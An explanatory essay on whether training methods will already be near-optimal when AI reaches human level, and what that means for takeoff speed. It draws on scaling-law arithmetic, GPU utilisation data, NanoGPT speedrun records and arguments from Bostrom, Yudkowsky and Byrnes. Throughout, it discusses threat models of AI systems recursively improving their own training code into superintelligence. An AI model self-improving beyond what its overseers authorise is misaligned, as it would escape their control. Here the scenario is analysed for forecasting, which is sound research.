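# Will the first human-level AI already be trained efficiently, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

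## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI at about the human level to AI far beyond it. Writers have considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries. One argument for a gradual takeoff is that before anyone builds a human-level AI, thousands of skilled people will have spent years looking for ways to train AI models with less computing power, and they will have found most of the big savings. An AI that then worked on its own training code would find little left to save. Further progress would have to come mainly from more and better chips, and people would have time to watch and react.

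The argument matters because the fastest takeoff scenarios depend on software improvements. A developer can start using a better training method the same day, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. If no large software gains remain, a system limited to its existing hardware cannot improve very far.

### Compute, loss and efficiency

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer that trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips, each averaging 40% of its peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, uses about 10^24 FLOP.

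A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") across a huge body of text, and later training stages turn it into an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, before those later stages. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, while a probability of one in four would give a loss of about 1.39. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity.

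Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a particular loss. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP and a new one needs half that, the new method is a 2x gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a chosen older method. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method four times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 4×10^24 FLOP by the standard of 2020. The researcher Tom Davidson uses such a unit, "2020-FLOP", in a takeoff model summarised in *the ai explosion might never happen*. An effective compute figure needs a reference year because the same run has a different effective compute by the standard of 2015.

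For a given method, loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve, which researchers commonly write as

L = E + A·C^(-α)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the amount of avoidable loss above E at a given amount of compute, and α sets how quickly that loss shrinks as compute grows. The relation assumes that the developer splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text.

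As an invented example, let E be 1.5, A be 100 and α be 0.1. At 10^20 FLOP, C^(-0.1) is 0.01, so the avoidable loss is 1.00 and the total loss is 2.50. Halving the avoidable loss takes 2^10 times as much compute, or about a thousand times. Exponents for language models are also small, so making progress through compute alone requires large increases in compute.

Now suppose someone finds a better method, which leaves E and α alone but lowers A from 100 to about 87.

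| Method | A | Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| New | 87 | 2.5×10^19 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| New | 87 | 10^20 | 0.87 | 2.37 |
| Old | 100 | 4×10^20 | 0.87 | 2.37 |

The new method reaches a loss of 2.50 with a quarter of the compute, so it is a 4x efficiency gain. Equivalently, a run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method does as well as a run of 4×10^20 FLOP with the old one, and that larger figure is its effective compute. Setting the two avoidable losses equal gives the general rule:

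efficiency multiplier = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

When α is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a 13% cut in A becomes a factor of four. An efficiency multiplier can therefore make a small change in loss seem much larger.

A single multiplier fully describes an improvement only if E and α stay the same. If the new method instead raises α from 0.10 to 0.11, and the two methods tie at 10^20 FLOP, the new one is about 3x as efficient at 10^25 FLOP and 10x at 10^30. This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of training compute. A method that lowers E can reach losses that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, and at those losses the multiplier has no finite value.

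The argument for a gradual takeoff depends on headroom, the factor by which efficiency could still improve before reaching a practical limit. If the best feasible method would need a hundredth of the compute of today's method, the headroom is 100x, which is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or between six and seven doublings.

### Human level and takeoff speed

"Human-level AI" here means AI that can do the work of human AI researchers. A laboratory could ask such a system to find a cheaper training method, and it would propose candidates, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results about as well as a competent staff member. It might still be unable to do other jobs, such as plumbing. This narrow definition suits the question because the worry about a fast takeoff is that AI will speed up AI research, which only requires it to be good at AI research. Many of the older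 sources use the term more broadly, to mean a machine that matches people at all kinds of work.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Most people would call a ten-year takeoff slow and a ten-day one fast, but writers measure takeoff between different points. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measured from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson's median estimate for that period is 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

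*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, uses "takeoff speed" in another sense, to mean the growth rate of the world economy once human-level AI has matured. Its table of well-known positions lists the economist Robin Hanson as expecting no intelligence explosion and no sudden jump in AI capabilities, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. His view could be called slow or fast, depending on which of these measures is used.

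The efficiency argument counts most directly against the scenario that *Foom & Doom 1* describes, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. The argument is much weaker against a takeoff that lasts several years while new data centres keep opening.

### Where the argument comes from

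Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary by writing the pace of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. If both double, the pace of improvement stays the same. Bostrom expected effort to rise after AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and talent, and later because the AI would do much of the work of improving itself. He was less sure about the recalcitrance of AI algorithms. It might be very low if, for instance, one last insight arrived when everything else was already in place. On balance, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

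In these terms, the claim is that training software will be highly recalcitrant by the time AI reaches human level. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* came close to stating it. Bostrom had listed some easy gains that might be available to a new human-level AI, such as reading the whole internet at high speed or moving onto more hardware. The participant answered that developers would probably have to exploit every such source just to reach human level, and that it would be surprising to find these "still sitting untouched". A second participant suggested that a system might be unable to use those resources until it crosses some threshold of ability, but admitted that the threshold would itself need explaining.

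The reasoning in that exchange about data and hardware also applies to training code. If people can find a gain without the help of a human-level AI, they have probably found it already. The reasoning has the same gap here, because some gains may be beyond human researchers or take more time than they have, and those would still be undiscovered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a system gains by reinvesting its thinking in better thinking. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The paper's closest scenario to the claim is the "intelligence fizzle", in which k is well below 1. The easy discoveries run out quickly, and an amount of work w returns only log(w), so reinvestment hardly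 helps. If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.9, and adding those 6.9 units to the work raises the next return by less than 0.01. Yudkowsky presented this as one of several positions and argued at length for the explosive one.

The same paper has a section called "One-Time Gains", which is about human evolution rather than software running out of improvements. It considers the argument that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees partly because they crossed certain thresholds, above all the ability to share knowledge through language. A species crosses such a threshold only once, so the leap from chimpanzee to human may be a poor guide to what the next improvement in brains or algorithms would bring. Yudkowsky answered that all gains from optimisation are in a sense one-time gains, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new ones have kept coming. He was willing to believe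 that humans had crossed some thresholds, but doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%.

This reply applies fairly well to training methods. A laboratory can adopt a given trick only once, but that alone is no reason to expect the supply of tricks to end at human level in particular, or to continue at its old pace, which a fast takeoff would need at least.

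Yudkowsky came closer to the claim when discussing speed. Some friends had suggested that the first advanced AI might already be running on a large share of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that needs that much hardware and has worse algorithms should, other things being equal, gain more from better algorithms. Heavy use of compute would then be a sign that the AI has room to improve. This argument depends heavily on other things being equal, because a task can require a lot of compute even with the best method. Yudkowsky said he was generally uncertain about this.

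The most direct debate over software took place on the forum LessWrong in the early 2010s, under a post titled *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). The post gave several reasons to expect smooth growth, including diminishing returns. In its model, all possible software improvements are sorted by how much they gain per unit of difficulty and grouped into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. Progress keeps a steady doubling time only if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before. If difficulty rises faster, growth falls below exponential.

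Another reason came from the history of compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. The post cited an estimate that all compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs run only 3.3 times faster if they worked mostly with whole numbers, and 8.1 times faster if they worked mostly with floating-point numbers.

A commenter on the post argued that efficiency has a limit because, for any task on given hardware, some program is the best possible one, and that program is 100% efficient by definition. A program that is 25% efficient can therefore double its efficiency at most twice. The commenter added that programmers usually get their biggest gains early, by choosing the right general algorithms and data structures, and that refining the details afterwards brings smaller and smaller gains.

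The arithmetic is correct, but the 25% was an illustration, and no one had measured it for any AI system. The same commenter pointed out that no general procedure exists for finding the most efficient program for a problem, so although a limit exists, there is no simple way to tell how far away it is. For a few basic procedures, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, known algorithms are already close to the best possible, but it is unclear whether training an AI model resembles them.

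Another commenter objected to the compiler figures because recompiling an old program doesn't change its algorithm. The commenter wrote that the gain is more likely to be three orders of magnitude if the old program is compared with a modern one that solves the same underlying problem. As evidence, the commenter cited a graph from a 2004 report on scientific computing. It covered simulations of magnetohydrodynamics (the flow of electrically conducting fluids), which the commenter thought typical of a wide class of problems in computational mathematics. The commenter added that the first human-level AI would likely use "a lot of relatively new and suboptimal algorithms almost by definition."

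When questioned, this commenter admitted to some handwaving and tried to give a better argument. The commenter said that whatever separates a general AI from a specialised one must be new, and that people rarely find the best algorithm for a complicated problem on the first try. The commenter added that even sorting a list has a hundred algorithms, and the best one depends on the application and the hardware. Someone else in the thread remarked that humans are bad at perfection, and a sceptic replied that an imperfect program need not have much room for improvement.

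The two sides were partly talking about different things. An 8x gain from compilers with the algorithm held fixed is compatible with a 1,000x gain when the algorithm can change, and training efficiency includes both. A program at 25% of its maximum efficiency has two doublings left, while a thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. The simulation example shows that ten doublings are possible even in a field full of capable people who cared about speed. But that gain took decades and came in one branch of scientific computing, and AI training could be much further along in its optimization by the time it produces a human-level system.

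A decade after the LessWrong thread, Jacob Cannell (2023) wrote in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the valid technical arguments for and against a sudden takeoff are mostly about efficiency. Cannell considers a fast takeoff possible but unlikely.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Many people will have worked on training efficiency before AI reaches human level.
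2. So little headroom will remain at that point.
3. A fast takeoff on fixed hardware needs large headroom.

Hence takeoff will be slow.

The main objection to (1) is that if a new method is the first to reach human level, the earlier efficiency work may have gone into other methods. The main objection to (2) is that years of successful work show that there were gains to find, but not how many remain. The main objection to (3) is that a modest gain in efficiency might produce a large gain in research ability, so modest headroom could be enough for a fast takeoff.

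Claim (1) is hard to dispute as a statement about effort, because developers pay for their training compute and so have good reason to economise on it. Some people accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion, that a sudden takeoff is more likely if developers can optimise their methods quickly.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from effort to headroom. Developers stop looking for savings when the next one costs more to find than it is worth to them, so "well optimised" in practice means that few of the savings left are worth a human researcher's time, though there may still be many of them. A footnote in Yudkowsky's paper notes that a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, as training runs grow more expensive, human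 researchers will look for ever smaller savings before AI reaches their level, which favours the claim. But if AI then makes research labour much cheaper, savings that no laboratory had bothered with become worth having, which counts against it.

As for (3), large headroom looks necessary for a fast takeoff driven by software alone, unless small gains in efficiency produce large gains in ability. It is certainly not sufficient. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists three conditions for an intelligence explosion through software. Improvements must not become steeply harder to find, intelligence must have no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend more on researchers' intelligence than on physical processes that no one can speed up. Headroom bears most closely on the condition about ceilings. Showing that headroom is small would go a long way towards ruling out a software-driven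 explosion, but anyone who showed that it is large would still have to argue for the other two conditions.

Even large headroom might bring little improvement. Another comment under *Why AI may not foom* used the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, doubling the hardware lets the solver handle only one more city, 1,001 instead of 1,000. The reply was that a good approximate method avoids the worst case, and everyday AI tasks seldom require a perfect answer. The invented curve from earlier gives better returns than the worst case, but they are still small. On it, a 4x gain lowers the avoidable loss from 1.00 to 0.87, and a 1,000x gain lowers it to 0.50. The curve doesn't show how either change would affect an AI's skill as a researcher, and a small fall in loss might go with a large rise in skill.

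The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. They concern a fixed stock of hardware, but Bostrom noted that a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also includes a second route to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better hardware, which runs more AI systems, which then improve the hardware again. If all three premises hold, they imply only that better training software could not carry AI far beyond human level on existing chips. Whether the whole takeoff is slow would then depend on how quickly the supply of chips could grow.

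## What it means for training code to be well optimised

People use "well optimised" to mean at least three things, and whether years of effort leave little room for improvement depends on which one they mean. Code is *well implemented* if it keeps the chips busy with useful arithmetic. It is *well tuned* if its developers have found good settings for the method they chose, such as how far to adjust the model after each batch of text. It is *close to optimal* if no other method could reach the same performance with much less training compute. Long effort by skilled people is good evidence that code is well implemented and well tuned, but the argument for a gradual takeoff depends on the code being close to optimal.

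A program can use the processor fully and still be inefficient because its algorithm does unnecessary work. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and can take about 5×10^11 comparisons to sort a million items. Merge sort needs about 2×10^7, so even a perfect machine-code implementation of bubble sort would make about 25,000 times as many comparisons. Merge sort is close to optimal, because no method that works by comparing items can guarantee to sort a million of them in fewer than about 1.85×10^7 comparisons. Nobody has a comparable limit for training a language model, so we can't work out its remaining room for improvement in the same way.

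### How much of a chip a training run uses

Hardware utilisation, the usual measure of how well implemented a training run is, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run achieves. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes about 6N FLOP per token, plus some more that depends on the length of the text. Of the 6 operations per parameter, two (a multiplication and an addition) are for making the prediction, and about four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 6×10^10 FLOP per token. If a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second processes 7,000 tokens a second, its utilisation is 42%.

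Chips lose most of the rest waiting for their own memory or for other chips. The *Guide* estimates that communication takes 10–15% of the time on 64 chips in one common arrangement, and that splitting a model's layers into a pipeline across four groups of chips leaves them idle for another 15–25%. As a rule of thumb, it recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%.

A reader's comment under Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists utilisation of 30% to 55% for several large runs between 2019 and 2025. Some recent runs are lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection pretrained its open model Beam on NVIDIA's B300 chips at 21% in steady running, or 18% counting restarts. The report on another open model, *EngGPT2* (2026), gives an average of about 21% and a peak of 31%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*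 (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858×10^12 FLOP per second on each B300 chip, which is 38% of the chip's peak rate for 16-bit numbers.

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation | Gain if it reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% | 3.3x |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% | 2.2x |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% | 1.8x |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6x |
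| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% | 2.6x |
| *EngGPT2* | 2026 | up to 512 GPUs | 21% | 4.8x |
| Tao and colleagues | 2026 | 512 B300 | 38% | 2.6x |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2026 | B300 | 18–21% | 4.8–5.6x |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because a chip has a different peak rate for each number format. Tao and colleagues did much of their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, their 38% would be about 19%. A developer who trains with 4-bit numbers but divides by the 16-bit peak can get a figure above 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out.

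A run at 40% of the advertised peak can gain at most 2.5x, or 1.3 doublings, from better use of the same chips in the same number format. Even the 18% run could gain only 2.5 doublings. The practical limit may be lower. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a single large matrix multiplication, about the easiest work for such a chip, reached only three quarters of the advertised peak on NVIDIA's L40S. If 75% were the true ceiling, a run at 40% would have 1.9x left. On two consumer chips, the same kind of test slightly exceeded the advertised peak, so the advertised figure can understate the practical limit as well as overstate it.

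### Low-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention

A developer can also raise a chip's peak speed by storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and recent chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. But using fewer bits increases rounding error, which can make the model learn less from the same text.

Developers are now moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found that the model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run and its test scores were largely unaffected. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) used the format for up to 25 trillion tokens, with a loss less than 1% above that of a 16-bit run, but had to keep the most sensitive layers in higher precision. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*,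 several 4-bit set-ups ended with losses 0.87% to 2.88% above the 16-bit result.

Even gaps this small can correspond to large differences in compute. On the invented curve from the previous section, at a total loss of 2.50, a 0.87% higher loss is equivalent to training with about 20% less compute. A 2.88% higher loss is equivalent to training with half the compute, which would cancel a doubling of speed. Real curves differ, and NVIDIA's unchanged test scores suggest that the practical harm can be smaller.

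Finding the recipe that degrades the model least can also take a long run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model over a trillion tokens, and their ranking settled only late in training. Short tests identified recipes that failed outright, but they didn't show which would work well at scale.

Byrnes notes that the number of bits can only be reduced so far, since a number can't have less than one bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, which leaves only two more. Each halving also needs chips that handle the smaller format quickly, so a system confined to its existing chips would gain little speed from 2-bit numbers if those chips had no fast 2-bit arithmetic.

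FlashAttention (2022) is the best-known improvement in implementation. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the others in the text. A straightforward program computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the table of scores to the chip's main memory, and reads it back. For 8,000 tokens the table has 64 million entries, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles that fit in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and keeps running totals so that it never has to store the full table. The result is the same apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speedup at two to three times over standard implementations.

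Speeding up attention has a limited effect on training time because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes 30% of training time, making it three times faster cuts the total by 20%, a 1.25x speedup, and making it instantaneous would give 1.43x. Reducing memory traffic also stops helping once traffic is no longer the bottleneck. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, October 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on one of NVIDIA's newer chips, though one common case became 1.5% slower.

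### Why engineers keep redoing the work

FlashAttention has reached a fourth version partly because chips have changed. The right tile size depends on how much fast memory a chip has, which varies between generations. FlashAttention-3 added 8-bit arithmetic, which older chips don't support. On the newer Blackwell chips, matrix multiplication is fast enough that other steps, which used to take little time by comparison, can become the bottleneck.

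Larger clusters also create optimisation work. A developer can't keep adding tokens to each training step without wasting some of them, so adding chips eventually means giving each chip fewer tokens per step. The chips then spend a larger share of their time exchanging results. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes code that hides or removes much of this communication on racks of 72 linked GPUs.

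Well-optimised code can also become inefficient when the model changes. The training code of Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI was built for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. They then turned to mixture-of-experts models, which hold many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few. In early tests, throughput fell as they added experts, even though the useful arithmetic per token barely changed, because the old code kept gathering and releasing every expert's weights. They redesigned much of the system and found that several promising ideas didn't improve it. For example, communicating and computing at the same time, a standard technique, could slow the computation by more than it saved.

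Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. In one example, a company at 60% utilisation buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the new connections between them, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers have made a real 1.5x improvement, but counting both that and the growth in chips counts part of the progress twice. Measured speedups also combine hardware gains with changes in utilisation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's training library ran the model DeepSeek-V3 at 368 TFLOP per second on an H100 and 1,233 on a GB300. Of that 3.4x increase, about 2.5x comes from the newer chip's higher 16-bit peak, and the remaining 1.3x comes from higher utilisation.

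The first human-level AI will probably be trained with code that isn't fully optimised, particularly if its chips are new. But better code would have sped up the published training runs by a factor of about two to six at most, so if a takeoff needs ten doublings, nearly all of them would have to come from elsewhere.

High utilisation is also weak evidence about other aspects of training efficiency, because it only measures how well a given method uses the hardware. Suppose a laboratory moves from a dense model at 40% utilisation to a mixture-of-experts model at 20%. If the new design needs half the training compute to reach the same performance, which is roughly Byrnes's estimate, the two runs take equally long. The new code is worse implemented but closer to optimal, and the laboratory may be able to recover half of the lost utilisation.

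### A small model trained ever faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is probably the best public record of people tuning one fixed task. The task is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, as fast as possible, on eight H100 chips. It began from a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. Entrants may change almost anything except the text itself. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, keeps the records, and these are some of the early ones:

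| Date | Time (minutes) | Change that set the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate; a newer way to encode word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the weights |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several small changes to the model's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | A more flexible attention program and longer stretches of text |
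| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Mixed long and short attention, and other refinements |

One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library most AI researchers use. That change alone made training 9% faster.

By early 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, down from 10 billion at the start. The token count had fallen by a factor of 14 and the training time by a factor of 15, so the chips processed tokens only about 10% faster. Almost all of the gain came from learning more from each token. Engineering sped up parts of the work, but other changes presumably added about as much work per token as it saved.

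Progress then slowed sharply. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In June 2026, a solution found by an automated system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds (Recursive, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, 2026). The first 15x speedup took less than eight months, or about two months per doubling, while the next 2.3x took 17 months, or about 14 months per doubling.

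The total of about 35x makes the slack look larger than it was at the frontier. The starting code was a simple reproduction of a 2019 model, and some of the early gains came from techniques already in use elsewhere. The best entry in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, a similar race for models that make predictions from tables of data, is 81 times faster than its baseline, but that baseline was also a first attempt. Muon's gain is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because a small group working in public had improved one of the most heavily studied parts of training. According to Jordan, models trained with Muon learn about 1.5 times as much from each example as with the standard rule, at under 2% extra running time. The developers of the large model Kimi K2 later used a version of it.

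Some of the gains shrink on larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark for $233. The older code cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, code from the same month was at least 3.4 times as fast as the baseline. The comparison is rough because the two results use different targets.

A version of the contest that allows changes only to the update rule and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time, leaves less room for improvement. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 AI models on it, starting from an already tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human result was then 2,600 steps, a 1.27-fold improvement on that baseline. The best AI run reached 2,726 steps in under nine days without internet access, and Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*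 reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method. This approach looks close to its limit, although 2,600 is only the best result anyone had found, and the true minimum could be far lower.

### GPT-2 for $73

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project allows changes to everything, including the data. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train the largest GPT-2, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes this 600x reduction to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and Karpathy expected the cost to fall further. The software company Apidog reports that training took 1.65 hours by March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

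Byrnes roughly splits the 600x into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better implementation and 8x from better data. The data share could plausibly be large because the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat is trained on text filtered for educational value, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked on Reddit.

The split is a plausibility check, not a measurement. Byrnes hadn't examined the details and says he has no experience of training language models. Only the total is known, so data could have contributed 16x and the learning algorithms 2.5x without changing it. One reader doubted that implementation could account for close to 10x, since TPUs already had good utilisation in 2019, but allowed that the original run might have been unusually inefficient.

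Excluding hardware, the gain is about 100x, or between six and seven doublings. OpenAI had able engineers and was paying for the chips, and Byrnes estimates that only 2.5x of the 100x came from poor implementation. So GPT-2's code could have been good by 2019 standards and still far from optimal. The size of the gain depends on whether better data counts as better code. If it doesn't, the gain is 12.5x over seven years, or 3.6 doublings.

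Good tuning also goes out of date as models grow. Until 2022, leading developers made their largest models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes suggests that developers kept making this mistake because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Karpathy had the same problem on a smaller scale, where the best settings for small models were often wrong for the final one.

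### Two schools of thought

Byrnes describes an older disagreement that underlies this question. In what might be called the quick-ceiling view, people working on a machine learning task soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, where researchers start doing something different instead of doing the same thing better. In the long-haul view, any such task has a huge number of possible improvements, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find.

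Byrnes loosely associates the quick-ceiling view with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who made a version of the claim in 2018. Christiano imagined giving smart graduate students from 1990 a large budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, including chips, software tools and data. He thought it plausible that 20 good students could get close to the state of the art in three years, in learning both from labelled examples and by trial and error. That would be 60 person-years of work to recover most of what the whole field had achieved in 27 years. Christiano made no exception for paradigm shifts, so his version is stronger than the one Byrnes defends.

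Nobody can run that experiment, and hindsight makes it hard to judge. An idea that looks obvious once it works may have had a hundred equally reasonable rivals. But the two views do make different predictions about things people can observe:

- On the quick-ceiling view, gains on a fixed task should be rapid at first and then dry up, and a small, capable team should be able to catch up with a large one within a few years. Most long-run progress would come from chips, data and occasional new methods.
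- On the long-haul view, gains should continue for as long as people keep working, newcomers should stay well behind, and a mature method should still have large savings in it.

The speedrun's first eight months fit the quick-ceiling view well, as does the small gap between the tuned baseline and the human record in the contest Prime Intellect used. The later 2.3x gain and Muon, which came after years of work on update rules, fit it less well. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the quick-ceiling view on balance, but calls this weak evidence.

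Neither view alone is enough to predict the speed of takeoff. The argument for a gradual takeoff depends on something like the quick-ceiling view being true of whatever method first reaches human level. If the long-haul view is right, much work would remain at that point, and AI researchers could do it quickly. A hundred thousand of them working at human speed would complete 5,000 person-years of work in under three weeks, leaving aside the time experiments take. Byrnes, however, holds the quick-ceiling view and expects a sudden takeoff, because he expects a new kind of AI to replace language models and thinks its developers would need little time to make it efficient.

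## How fast training efficiency has improved

On the quick-ceiling view, the compute needed to reach a fixed score should fall for a while and then level off. Published measurements show it still falling, but estimates of the rate vary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies measure.

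### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure progress in training efficiency is to count how much arithmetic newer methods need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They trained later designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown calculated each design's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it.

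EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the FLOP per pass, so its training compute was 44 times smaller. That means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year. Over the same seven years, the original version of Moore's law (a doubling of chip efficiency every two years) would give 11x.

This method holds the task, the data and the score fixed, and it counts FLOP, so faster chips don't affect the result. The result still depends on small choices in training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, so if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. The learning rate sets how far each update adjusts the model. Lowering it smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made newer models look two to four times more efficient, although it hardly changed their final accuracy.

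The choice of target score matters more. If the target is easy, an older model can reach it with a little extra compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. If it is hard, the older model might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it at all. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the rate of progress estimated this way could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

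### Fitting a curve with a time term

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by using many published ImageNet results at once. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. The part for compute has the form

effective compute (in logarithms) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

Suppose a model predicts accuracy from the year, with coefficient b, and the natural log of training compute, with coefficient c. Waiting a year for better methods then improves accuracy as much as multiplying the compute by e^(b/c). "Algorithmic progress in computer vision" found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

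Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their equation splits avoidable loss into a part that shrinks with the number of parameters, N, and a part that shrinks with the number of training tokens, D:

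L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b set how quickly the two parts shrink over time for fixed N and D. Later models of the same size therefore behave like larger and larger models from the reference year. Effective size doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years.

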